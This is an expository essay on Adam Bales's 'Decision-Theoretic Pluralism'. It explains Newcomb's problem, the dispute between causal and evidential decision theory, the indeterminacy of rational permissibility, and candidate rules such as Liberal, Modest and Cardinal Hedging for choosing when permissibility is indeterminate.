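# Adam Bales's "Decision-Theoretic Pluralism": can causal and evidential decision theory both be right?

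## Newcomb's problem and the deadlock between two theories of choice

Decision theory is the study of how people should choose when they are unsure what their options will lead to. Most decision theorists agree on the basic method, which is to multiply the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total, called its expected utility. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act that you can expect to cause the best outcome. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act whose performance would be evidence of the best outcome on average. The two theories usually recommend the same act. For example, studying for an exam is good evidence that you will pass because it helps you to pass.

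Causal and evidential decision theory sometimes recommend different acts, and philosophers have argued for fifty years about which theory is right when that happens. Adam Bales proposed a way out of their deadlock over Newcomb's problem in "Decision-Theoretic Pluralism" (*Philosophical Quarterly*, 2018). He thinks that each theory is part of the true account of rational choice, because it is indeterminate which acts are rationally permissible, meaning rational to choose given what you believe and want.

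### The puzzle and the two formulas

Robert Nozick published the puzzle in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who first thought of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday a predictor forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. You know all this, and you care only about the money.

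| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write both theories in a single notation. They divide the state of the world into factors K that your act cannot influence and factors C that it can. Pr stands for your probabilities, u for how much you value a complete outcome, and the bar in Pr(K | A) means "given that you do A". The expected utility of an act A is then:

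EDT: V(A) = Σ_K Pr(K | A) × Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

CDT: U(A) = Σ_K Pr(K) × Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

The formulas differ only in how they weight each K. EDT uses the probability of K given the act, and CDT uses K's unconditional probability. Isaacs and Levinstein see the appeal of both. Your act can't affect K, so it seems strange to let the act change the weight on K. But if you want to know how well you would do by performing A, it also seems right to look only at the worlds in which you perform A, and Pr(K | A) is how likely K is in those worlds.

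In Newcomb's problem the contents of the opaque box belong to K, since the predictor filled it yesterday. Nothing in C matters, because the contents and your act together fix the payoff. The EDT sums are:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

For CDT, let p be your unconditional probability that the opaque box is full:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
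- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever p is, so a follower of CDT needs no opinion about p or about how good the predictor is. A follower of EDT does need one. With a predictor of reliability r, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when $1,000,000 × r exceeds $1,000,000 × (1 − r) + $1,000. This is true whenever r is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss.

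### The case for taking both boxes

By the time you choose, the million is either in the opaque box or not. Two-boxing gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it does better in every state of the world.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* strengthens this argument with an imaginary friend. She helped to prepare the boxes, knows what is in the opaque one, and has agreed to signal which choice would leave you better off. She will signal that you should take both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full. So you know her advice in advance, and you could follow it without looking at the signal, or even if she didn't exist. One-boxers act against what they know any fully informed friend would recommend.

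Dominance is not always a safe principle, though. A student might reason that she will either pass or fail her exam, and that either way she would have more fun if she didn't study. Not studying then dominates studying, but the reasoning is plainly bad because it ignores her chances of passing, which in Schwarz's version she puts at 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. The usual repair is to apply dominance only where the states are independent of the acts, but independence can be causal or probabilistic. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are causally independent of your choice but far from probabilistically independent of it, since the probability of a million is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing.

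If causal independence is enough, you should take both boxes. But someone who thinks it is enough has already accepted the CDT formula, which gives K the same weight for every act. An evidentialist will say that the two-boxer has repeated the student's mistake. The friend's advice does not answer this objection, because it also compares the two acts with the contents held fixed. Evidentialists agree that you should take both boxes once you *know* what is in them, but they deny that this settles what to do while you don't know.

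That denial has an odd consequence. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a variant in which the experimenters will show you the contents unless you pay them $1. A follower of EDT knows that if she sees inside she will take both boxes, and that the predictor has very likely foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If she doesn't see inside, she will take only the opaque box and very likely find $1 million, so she pays the $1. Isaacs and Levinstein call the case "troublesome" for EDT but don't rest their own argument on it, since paying stops her later self from making a choice that she already regards as worse.

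### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The best-known argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. If the predictor is 99% accurate, people who one-box get $990,000 on average, and people who two-box get $11,000. Everyone can see this in advance, so one-boxers ask why two-boxers end up poorer if two-boxing is the rational choice.

Those averages match the numbers in the EDT calculation above, which hints at the problem. David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answered for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million. It wasn't there when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". In Schwarz's analogy, people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by switching to business class. On this view, a one-boxer who finds the million took $1,000,000 when $1,001,000 was available, while a two-boxer who gets $1,000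 would otherwise have got nothing.

Lewis was a committed two-boxer, but he asked whether one-boxers also had to accept his answer. He concluded, with regret, that they can't agree that a good enough predictor could reward irrational people whatever rationality turns out to be. Suppose the predictor announces that from now on it will put the million in the box only for people it expects to make the choice that is irrational *by the standard of EDT*. No such case is possible, because every answer to which choice is irrational contradicts itself. If one-boxing were irrational, the predictor would reward it, so one-boxing would be excellent evidence of a million and EDT would favor it. The same reasoning applies to two-boxing. If the two acts were tied, neither would be irrational, so the predictor would never leave a million, and two-boxing would be ahead by $1,000, which would break the tie.

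A follower of CDT can know, as she chooses, that people who choose as she does end up poor, whereas a follower of EDT can end up poor only unexpectedly. So the reply that the predictor has rigged the game against rational people makes sense by CDT's standard of rationality but not by EDT's. Each side can keep its view, which Lewis called a standoff.

### Stalemate

Terence Horgan, who defends one-boxing, reached much the same verdict from the other side in a 1985 essay, "Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate". He framed the dispute in terms of what the chooser has the power to do and, for simplicity, assumed an infallible predictor. The blogger thiagovscoelho (2025) reprints his arguments for each choice in *Against Newcomb*. A two-boxer reasons that, whether the opaque box is full or empty, she has the power to get its contents plus $1,000. A one-boxer reasons that she knows the prediction is correct,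 without relying on any evidence about which act she will perform, and so has no power to make it false. On this reasoning, she cannot get $1,001,000 or $0 and is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Each conclusion follows if you grant the notion of power behind it, and Horgan saw no neutral way to choose between the two notions.

Horgan did try to make the one-boxer's notion vivid. Imagine that you are a hungry prisoner due to die tomorrow. One box holds a delicious meal. The other holds a note that will set you free if the predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and otherwise it is empty. Horgan guessed that most two-boxers would "swallow hard and choose one box". He may be right, but a two-boxer can say about the note what she said about the million, that it is already in the box or it isn't. The story is therefore better evidence about what people would do under pressure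 than about what they should do.

Horgan later went further in *Essays on Paradoxes*, tracing the problem to the ordinary concept of practical rationality, which he thinks contains standards that can conflict directly. He remained a one-boxer, but his reason was that he would rather regret passing up $1,000 than regret being the kind of person for whom the predictor leaves an empty box.

Bales himself diagnoses why the wealth argument stalls in *Richness and rationality* (2018), a separate paper published in *Synthese*. It begins with a game in which comparing average winnings is obviously misleading. Each player presses a button marked "black" or "blonde". Black-haired players get $1,000,000 for pressing the button that matches their hair, blonde players get $100 for pressing theirs, and anyone who presses the wrong button gets nothing. If 99% of each group press the matching button, those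 who press "black" average $990,000 and those who press "blonde" average $99. Blonde players still shouldn't press "black", because they would get nothing for it.

The comparison about hair is unfair because the two groups started from different positions. Bales argues that you can judge the rationality of two groups' choices by their winnings only if their circumstances are alike in everything except the choice itself and whatever the choice makes a difference to. One-boxers and two-boxers usually face opaque boxes with different contents, so comparing them is fair only if your choice makes a difference to the contents. It does if making a difference means providing evidence, but not if it means causing. To use the wealth argument against CDT, you must therefore first reject the causal reading, which amounts to rejecting CDT. Bales finds the same problem in arguing for CDT on the ground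 that rational choice is about making a difference, because that argument has to assume that difference-making is causal.

### Attempts to break the deadlock

Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden accepted that the original wealth argument ends in deadlock, but in 2016 they offered a variant that they thought would not. Houdini, a perfect predictor, fills crates A, B and C according to which one he expects you to take. People who take A get $1,000,000, and people who take C get nothing, because Houdini leaves all three crates empty when he predicts C. Yet a follower of CDT seems bound to take C. B pays more than A if Houdini predicted A, and the same otherwise, so she rules out A. She is then sure that Houdini didn't predict A, because she won't take it. C pays more than B if he predicted B, and the same if he predicted C, so she rules out B too.

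In Newcomb's problem the causal and evidential comparisons favor different options, but Hare and Hedden argued that they don't conflict here. By the evidential comparison, taking C does worse than taking A. By the causal comparison the two tie, because someone facing three empty crates gets nothing no matter what she does. Neither comparison favors C, so they saw no stalemate. Bales replied that they had misidentified the source of the original deadlock. It came from the need to reject the causal comparison before the argument could start, not from two opposed rankings, and that need remains. By the causal comparison, people who take C did as well as they could have, so a convinced causalist has no reason to change position. The reply has less force for someone who gives both comparisons some weight, since a tie on one and a loss on the other would count against C.

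Other philosophers have tried to use arguments about wealth to support CDT. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells distinguishes doing well because of your opportunities from doing well because of your decisions, and he argues that a "why ain'cha rich?" argument succeeds against EDT in a new case he constructs. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a fictional two-boxer conclude that the mark of rationality is the wealth people create over the long run rather than the wealth they end up with.

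Isaacs and Levinstein think EDT is mistaken but concede that Newcomb's problem can't show it, so they look for a case where the mistake is more obvious. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to guarantee that any later light will also be red. The captors then erase his memory, and he is certain that he always makes the same decision on seeing red. If John doesn't pay, seeing a red light makes him 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, he may already have rigged the light he is seeing, so it is weaker evidence of torture, and his confidence is somewhere between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore recommends paying, even though paying can't affect the coin. Most people will find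 that foolish, which makes the case a stronger objection to EDT than Newcomb's problem. But Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the calculation fails for those who hold that evidence about where you are in your own life should not change your beliefs about what the world is like.

### How philosophers divide

Nozick reported in 1969 that people split almost evenly over the problem and that each side thought "the opposing half is just being silly" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*). Professional philosophers were still divided in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. Of the 1,071 who answered the question, 31.19% accepted or leaned toward taking one box, 39.03% accepted or leaned toward taking two, and 30.81% gave some other answer, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Another 714 skipped the question or felt they didn't know it well enough.

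Specialists are less divided. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of decision theorists favored two boxes and 21% favored one. That clear majority should count as some evidence for two-boxing, since decision theorists know the arguments best. But the group included only 48 people, and the one-boxers among them know the same arguments.

CDT or EDT may still be correct, even if its defenders have no argument that the other side must accept. But Bales's paper on the wealth argument ends by raising the possibility that the two sides' starting points differ so much that no neutral argument could ever decide between them. That would leave open whether one side is right but unable to prove it, or whether there is no single right answer.

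## Bales's claim that rational permissibility is indeterminate

In *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*, Bales argues that there is, in a limited sense, no single right answer. He claims that rational permissibility is indeterminate and that EDT and CDT each correspond to one *sharpening* of it, meaning one acceptable way of making an imprecise concept precise.

Bales thinks there is one question, about what it is rationally permissible to do, and that in some cases its answer is indeterminate. He does not claim that causal and evidential decision theory answer different questions.

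### Borderline cases

Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, explains indeterminacy with a swatch of paint that is neither clearly red nor clearly not red. You could draw a precise boundary around "red" in many ways, and the swatch would fall inside some of these boundaries and outside others. Several boundaries fit ordinary usage equally well, but others would be mistakes, such as one that included the color of grass. Acceptable boundaries, or sharpenings, must get the clear cases right and can differ only on the unclear ones.

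Bales says the same about permissibility. An option is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every sharpening, and indeterminately permissible if it is permissible on some and impermissible on others. Other philosophers had already argued that permissibility can be indeterminate. Dougherty, for example, thought that you may save a friend instead of a few strangers but not instead of very many strangers, and that for some number in between it is indeterminate whether you may save the friend. Rinard and Williams had made similar claims about rationality, and Williams's *Decision making under indeterminacy* models an undecided mind as a set of sharpened ones.

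Dougherty's example is like the paint, because the number of strangers can rise one at a time with no obvious place to stop. Newcomb's problem is different, because a causalist won't become more inclined to one-box as the predictor's accuracy rises from 60% to 99%. If permissibility is indeterminate here, the reason must be that two standards agree in almost every ordinary choice but disagree in this one. The phrase "biological mother" is a closer comparison. The woman who gave birth to a child used to be the woman whose egg the child came from. Egg donation made it possible for them to be different women, and the earlier use of the phrase didn't settle which one it applied to.

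### What is true on both sharpenings

Only one-boxing is permissible on the EDT sharpening, and only two-boxing is permissible on the CDT sharpening, so each act's permissibility is indeterminate. Permissibility is determinate where the theories agree, as they do about studying for an exam, so Bales's view doesn't change most everyday advice about rational choice.

To work out what else follows, you need a rule for statements that contain an imprecise concept. In his 2017 paper Bales assumes supervaluationism, the view that such a statement is determinately true when it is true on every sharpening. It is determinately false when it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise indeterminate. If EDT and CDT are the only two sharpenings, Newcomb's problem comes out like this:

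| Statement | EDT sharpening | CDT sharpening | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing is permissible | True | False | Indeterminate |
| Two-boxing is permissible | False | True | Indeterminate |
| Exactly one of the two acts is permissible | True | True | Determinately true |
| Both acts are permissible | False | False | Determinately false |
| Neither act is permissible | False | False | Determinately false |

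The third line, "Exactly one of the two acts is permissible", is true on the EDT sharpening because one-boxing is permissible there, and true on the CDT sharpening because two-boxing is. So it is determinately true, even though neither act is determinately the permissible one. Some philosophers find this hard to accept about any concept. They think that if exactly one act is permissible, there must be a fact about which one. But supervaluationism has the same consequence for colors. In a row of swatches shading from red to orange, it is determinately true that there is a last red swatch, though no swatch is determinately the last red one.

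The table also rules out the reading of pluralism on which you may take either one box or two, because "both acts are permissible" is false however you sharpen the concept of rational permissibility. Nor are both theories true without qualification, because on each sharpening one of them is wrong about Newcomb's problem. But you aren't in a dilemma where you act irrationally whatever you do, since "neither act is permissible" is also false on every sharpening.

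These results could change if there were more sharpenings, and Bales's thesis that each theory corresponds to one doesn't rule out others. A third sharpening on which the two acts tied would make it indeterminate whether exactly one is permissible. A weighted average of the two theories would rarely produce a tie. One-boxing is $979,000 ahead on the EDT sum and two-boxing is $1,000 ahead on the CDT sum, so the acts tie only if EDT's weight is exactly 1/980.

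The results also assume that EDT recommends one-boxing. Ellery Eells denied this in the early 1980s. As Isaacs and Levinstein recount, he held that the prediction and the act both stem from your beliefs and desires, and that you can feel their pull before you act. Once you account for that feeling, your act gives you no further evidence about the prediction, so you have no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. If he was right, the theories agree about Newcomb's problem and two-boxing is determinately required. Isaacs and Levinstein think it unclear whether his argument works for Newcomb's problem.

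### Ambiguity, relativism and ignorance

On Bales's view, a person in front of the boxes who asks what it is rational to do has one concept in mind, and that concept doesn't settle her case. Someone could instead say that EDT and CDT answer different questions, because "rational" has two meanings, as "bank" does. This goes further than Lewis, who named the one-boxers' conception of rationality "V-rationality", after the non-causal kind of expected utility that they maximize. If the word did have two meanings, one-boxing would be rational in one sense and two-boxing in the other, and the two camps could end their argument by saying which sense they meant. If Bales is right, clarifying the word won't help.

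Relativists would say that whether two-boxing is rational depends on who is speaking, or on the context. *A Contextualist Decision Theory* (2021) rejects the assumption that one set of principles holds for every agent at all times. It presents itself as a theory of how people use words such as "rational", and so not as a competitor to existing decision theories. Such a contextualist could say that "two-boxing is rational" was true when Lewis said it but would have been false if Horgan had said it. For Bales, the sentence is indeterminate whoever says it. His view therefore concedes less to the two camps than relativism does, since a relativist can accept that both have spoken the truth, while Bales can't accept that either has said something determinately true.

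Bales's view is hardest to distinguish from the view that one theory is correct and nobody knows which. People who hold that view agree with Bales that exactly one act is permissible and that we can't say which, but they think there is a fact about which one it is, and Bales doesn't. If they are right, it makes sense to be, say, 60% confident in CDT, and someone who knew everything could tell you whether CDT is correct, whereas if permissibility is indeterminate, even that person could tell you only that it is indeterminate.

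### From deadlock to indeterminacy

The following reasons for thinking that the answer is indeterminate, and not just unknown, are reconstructed from Bales's other papers. They are not a report of the argument in "Decision-Theoretic Pluralism".

Bales traced the deadlock to two readings of the idea that rational choice is about making a difference, one causal and one evidential. The two readings rarely favor different acts in everyday life, so ordinary use of the concept may never have settled which reading is correct. If it hasn't, both readings are acceptable ways of making the concept precise, and permissibility is indeterminate wherever they differ.

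Bales considers a similar idea about a different question, whether you may choose an option that is only indeterminately permissible. He suggests that the meanings of the words may not settle this either, since our language conventions "were not designed to cope with such cases".

This argument is weakest in its step from deadlock to indeterminacy. Nobody will ever know whether Julius Caesar had an odd or an even number of hairs when he died, but he had one or the other. Likewise, one of the two theories may be correct even if the deadlock never ends, and the decision theorists who favor two-boxing may be right.

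*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) also gives the fragmented literature as one likely reason for the lack of consensus. Authors use different notations and definitions, and they often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Better tools might end the dispute if fragmentation were its only cause, but when Isaacs and Levinstein put both theories in one notation, a disagreement over a single term remained. An agreed measure of performance would help more, but the argument over who ends up rich stalled because the two sides couldn't agree on one.

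A pluralist could press the defender of ignorance to say what unknown fact makes one theory correct, though this reply is not Bales's own. The two camps already agree about the predictor's record, the payoffs and the fact that your choice can't alter the contents of the opaque box. One possible answer is that there are truths about rationality that don't depend on how anyone uses the concept. A philosopher who believes in such truths can accept that ordinary usage leaves the question open and still hold that one theory is right. Some philosophers think that even "red" has a sharp boundary that nobody can know. So the argument from deadlock should persuade only people who think that our concept of rationality alone has to settle which acts are rational.

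### The Torture case

Another way to resist Bales is to deny that EDT is an acceptable sharpening. We would reject a definition of "red" that included grass, however precise it was, and we should likewise reject EDT if it gets a clear case of irrational choice wrong.

Isaacs and Levinstein offer such a case with John, the prisoner who can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red. To avoid the dispute about evidence of where you are in your own life, they add a second fair coin, which decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. John therefore can't have the same experience twice, and all the major views support the same calculation.

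Suppose that he sees a dim red light. To follow the calculation, imagine 2,000 prisoners in his position, with the first coin landing tails for 1,000 of them. These are the numbers who see a dim red light at some point:

| | Will be tortured | Will go free | Share who will be tortured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 900 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Everyone pays on seeing red | 945 | 145 | about 0.867 |

Paying adds 45 prisoners to each group. These prisoners saw a bright red light first and paid, and their second light is dim red when it would otherwise have been dim green. The same 1,000 prisoners will be tortured whether or not anyone pays. But when a prisoner sees a dim red light, his credence that he will be tortured is about 0.867 if he pays and 0.9 if he doesn't. Under EDT, he should pay if he minds torture far more than losing a dollar, but under CDT, he should keep his money because the coin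 has already landed.

Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the usual argument from wealth counts against EDT here, because people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't, and they are poorer.

They have some sympathy with the thought behind pluralism. They write that each theory does best by its own standard, and that almost any verdict can be justified in some fairly natural sense (citing Horgan and Bales's 2018 paper). They conclude that the strongest objection to a sensible theory is a case that makes its standard look foolish. Such a case seriously threatens Bales's view. If it is as clear that John shouldn't pay as it is that grass isn't red, EDT is not an acceptable sharpening. If CDT is then the only acceptable sharpening left, two-boxing is determinately required.

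Bales published his paper five years before this case appeared, so the replies that follow are not his. A pluralist could consistently accept the result and say that it is indeterminate whether John may pay. Few people will believe this, because the case has no uncanny predictor to confuse intuitions and John's dollar buys him only less alarming evidence.

A pluralist could instead repair the evidential sharpening, perhaps by requiring that an act be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best once you suppose that you have decided on it. Paying fails this test, because if John supposes that he has decided to pay, his credence in torture is already 0.867 and handing over the dollar only makes him poorer. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that a requirement like this would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they are wary of it because it sometimes forbids every available act. A worse drawback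 for a pluralist is that it also rules out one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If you suppose that you have decided to one-box, you are almost sure that the opaque box is full, and taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The repaired theory therefore agrees with CDT about Newcomb's problem, and the indeterminacy disappears.

A better reply is to replace EDT with another theory that favors one-boxing. Isaacs and Levinstein mention two such theories. Functional decision theory evaluates an act by what would happen if your decision procedure selected it, both when you run the procedure and when the predictor modeled it. Cohesive decision theory says to do what, at the start of your life, you would have wanted to bind yourself to do. Both theories recommend one-boxing, but not because it is good news. Functional decision theory also implies that John should keep his dollar, since his procedure has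 no influence on the coin. If the sharpenings were CDT and a theory of this kind, permissibility in Newcomb's problem would still be indeterminate. But this thesis would differ from Bales's, because EDT would no longer be one of the sharpenings.

### Bales's defenses of causal decision theory

Pluralism also needs CDT to be an acceptable sharpening, and CDT has awkward cases of its own. Andy Egan published an influential one in 2007. Bales (2018), in *Intentions and instability*, retells it as the story of Lil, who has a button that permanently deactivates all androids. She would quite like to be rid of them, but she cares much more about staying alive. She thinks there is only a 1% chance that she is an android herself. She also believes that only an android would be likely to press the button. If ridding the world of androids is worth 5 and her own death −100, CDT gives:

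- Pressing: 0.01 × (−95) + 0.99 × 5 = 4
- Refraining: 0

So CDT seems to tell Lil to press, though if she does she will almost certainly turn out to have killed herself.

Bales replies that decision theory evaluates intentions, which people can reconsider before they act. Once Lil intends to press, she becomes 99% sure that she is an android, and the expected utility of pressing falls to −94. Because her life is now at stake, she has good reason to reconsider, and she changes her mind. She has no comparable reason to reconsider her new intention, since by keeping it she could lose only the chance to be rid of the androids. If she can foresee this, she won't form the intention to press, because she would only have to make the effort of abandoning it.

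Bales doesn't claim that this reply is decisive, since it assumes an account of intentions that draws largely on the philosopher Michael Bratman. If the reply works, though, it helps the pluralist. Under EDT, Lil should already refrain, because pressing would be strong evidence that she is about to die. If she should also refrain under CDT, then refraining is determinately permissible and pressing is not, which is what most people think about the case.

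*Intentions and instability* appeared online in December 2018 and in print in 2020. Bales defended CDT again in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders* (2022), where he answered two arguments that decision theory has bad practical results. He does not retract his pluralism in either paper. A pluralist has as much reason as a causalist to show that an objection to CDT fails, because an objection that refuted CDT would remove one of the two sharpenings.

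Bales's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Decision and Dependence*, is harder to reconcile with pluralism. In it he concluded that CDT is a robust theory that decision theorists should build on rather than replace. But he probably wrote the thesis before the pluralism paper, since his work on the paper was supported by a junior research fellowship, which usually follows a doctorate.

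## How to choose when permissibility is indeterminate

A paint swatch can be on the border between red and orange, but someone facing Newcomb's problem must take either one box or two. If the permissibility of each act is indeterminate, pluralism seems to give her no advice.

In his 2017 paper on indeterminate permissibility, Bales asks which options are *choiceworthy*, meaning fit to choose, all things considered, even when it is indeterminate whether they are permissible. His discussion is general and never mentions Newcomb's problem, so the applications of his rules to that problem below are not his.

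### Conservative, Liberal and a counterexample

Susanna Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) is about people whose beliefs fit a set of probability functions instead of one. Rinard treats each function as a sharpening, and she denies that a decision theory must count every action as either permissible or impermissible. Bales uses the name Conservative for a rule he finds in her view. Under this rule, an option is choiceworthy if it is determinately permissible and not choiceworthy if it is determinately impermissible. If it is indeterminately permissible, there is no fact of the matter about whether it is choiceworthy.

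Williams gives more definite advice in *Decision making under indeterminacy*, and Bales turns it into a rule called Liberal. If any options are determinately permissible, all and only those are choiceworthy. If none are, all and only the indeterminately permissible options are choiceworthy. Williams's reason is that anyone who criticizes you for choosing an indeterminately permissible option must favor a sharpening on which it is impermissible over one on which it is permissible, and has no neutral reason to do so. He compares these choices to decriminalized acts, which nobody will punish even if they remain illegal.

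Bales gives one counterexample to both rules. Alice is about to enter a cabinet, and it will be indeterminate whether the person who comes out, After-Alice, is Alice. Before entering, she must choose whether After-Alice will receive $20,000, receive $1, or watch Alice's brother Bob receive $100,000. Alice wants money for herself and doesn't care how much strangers have. She hates Bob and would prefer him to be poor, but if she has to watch him receive money, her sense of family duty makes her value his money as much as her own.

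If After-Alice is Alice, Bob's $100,000 is the best option, followed by the $20,000 and then the $1. If After-Alice is someone else, the $20,000 and the $1 tie, because both go to a stranger, and Bob's money comes last. Choosing the $1 would be absurd, but it is permissible on the second sharpening. Liberal therefore allows it, and Conservative implies there is no fact about whether it is choiceworthy.

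Bales calls an option *indeterminacy-dominated* when some alternative is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one. The $20,000 dominates the $1 in this sense, and Bales concludes that no indeterminacy-dominated option is choiceworthy. This also undermines the argument for Liberal, since a critic can object to the $1 by comparing the options across all the sharpenings, without endorsing any one of them.

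The same thing can happen with the boxes. Suppose that two-boxers must use either their left or their right hand, and that the predictor foresees 99% of left-handed two-boxing but only 90% of right-handed two-boxing. With p again standing for your probability that the opaque box is full, the values are:

| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $990,000 | p × $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxing, right hand | $101,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
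| Two-boxing, left hand | $11,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

The left hand is $90,000 worse than the right on the EDT sharpening and no better on the CDT sharpening, so it is indeterminacy-dominated. Liberal still allows it, because it ties for best under CDT. A committed causalist won't mind, but a pluralist thinks EDT is part of the truth about rational choice, and so has a reason to use the right hand and none to use the left.

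Bales suggests that defenders of Conservative could reply that there are no facts about choiceworthiness in these cases, and that dominated options merely strike us as less reasonable. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't help the person in front of the boxes choose. It also seems wrong about Alice's case, since "you could have had $20,000 at no cost" sounds like a reason rather than a report of how people feel.

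### Compromises

Many rules exclude dominated options. To choose among these rules, Bales imagines three options that one sharpening ranks in one order and another ranks in reverse. The middle option is best on neither sharpening, so it is determinately impermissible. The question is whether it could ever be choiceworthy.

If indeterminacy is like uncertainty, it should sometimes be reasonable to choose a determinately impermissible option as a compromise, though you might think "choiceworthy" doesn't apply to such an option. People who are uncertain often do well to choose an option that they know isn't the best. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, describes a doctor who can't tell which of two conditions her patient has. Each of two drugs would cure one condition completely but kill a patient with the other. A third drug would almost completely cure either condition, so she should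 give that one.

Bales offers rules both for those who reject compromises and for those who accept them, without taking sides. For those who reject compromises, he proposes Modest. Under Modest, determinately permissible options are choiceworthy, determinately impermissible options are not, and indeterminately permissible options are choiceworthy if and only if they are not indeterminacy-dominated. For those who accept compromises, he first tries Ordinal Hedging, under which any option is choiceworthy if and only if it is not indeterminacy-dominated. If some option is determinately permissible, both rules select only determinately permissible options.

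Ordinal Hedging allows some bad compromises, though. Bertha, who is entirely selfish, will enter the cabinet in a week. She can get $100 now (Before), arrange for After-Bertha to get $1,000 (After), or arrange for $50.01 now and $50.01 for After-Bertha (Both).

| | After-Bertha is Bertha | After-Bertha is not Bertha | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| After | $1,000 | $0 | 1,000 |
| Before | $100 | $100 | 200 |
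| Both | $100.02 | $50.01 | 150.03 |

Nothing dominates Both, so Ordinal Hedging allows it. But compared with Before, Both gains Bertha two cents on one sharpening and costs her $49.99 on the other. Bales therefore proposes Cardinal Hedging, which accounts for the size of such differences. On this principle, an option is choiceworthy if and only if no other option has a higher sum of values across all the sharpenings. In Bertha's case, the choiceworthy option is After.

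One of MacAskill's examples raises the puzzle about compromises, although he uses it to discuss uncertainty. You face two versions of Newcomb's problem at once, with a perfect predictor. In the first, the visible box holds a stick of gum and the opaque box may hold the means to save a million children. In the second, the visible box holds the means to save a million children, and the opaque box may hold the means to save another million plus a stick of gum. EDT recommends one-boxing in both, and CDT recommends two-boxing in both. If you one-box in the first and two-box in the second, you fall short of the best option by only a stick of gum by each theory's standard. If you follow one theory in both problems, you fall short by about a million lives by the other's standard.

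MacAskill thinks you should choose the mixture. Cardinal Hedging requires it, but Modest forbids it because it is best on neither sharpening. Williams would forbid it too. In *Decision making under indeterminacy*, he considers a patient on the border between life and death. A doctor who doesn't know whether a patient is alive might sensibly try a mediocre but cheap treatment. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, then excellent treatment is best on one sharpening and no treatment is best on the other, and Williams concludes that the doctor must choose one of those two. Refusing to compromise gains only a stick of gum in the case of the boxes, so his verdict is harder to accept there than for the patient.

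### The rules applied to Newcomb's problem

This is how the five rules apply to the ordinary problem and the two variants. Cardinal Hedging's verdicts assume equal weights for the two theories. For the two problems with money, they also assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to you.

| Rule | Ordinary problem | Left-handed two-boxing | MacAskill's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | No fact about either act | No fact | Not choiceworthy |
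| Liberal | Both acts choiceworthy | Choiceworthy | Not choiceworthy |
| Modest | Both acts choiceworthy | Not choiceworthy | Not choiceworthy |
| Ordinal Hedging | Both acts choiceworthy | Not choiceworthy | Choiceworthy |
| Cardinal Hedging | Only one-boxing choiceworthy | Not choiceworthy | Choiceworthy |

Three of the rules let you take either one box or two. This is consistent with the earlier result that "both acts are permissible" is determinately false, because an act can be choiceworthy without being determinately permissible.

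Rules that allow both acts can leave you worse off when one choice follows another. In Isaacs and Levinstein's variant, you can pay $1 to avoid seeing inside the opaque box. Paying is permissible on the EDT sharpening, and two-boxing afterwards is permissible on the CDT sharpening. Liberal, Modest and Ordinal Hedging, applied to one choice at a time, permit you to do both. But on either sharpening you would then be $1 worse off than if you had looked and two-boxed.

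Williams found a similar problem for his own view. Someone could follow one sharpening and make an investment, then follow another and sell it back at a loss. One of his solutions in *Decision making under indeterminacy* is that once you have acted, you should disregard any sharpening on which that act was impermissible. On this solution, if you have paid not to look, you must then one-box.

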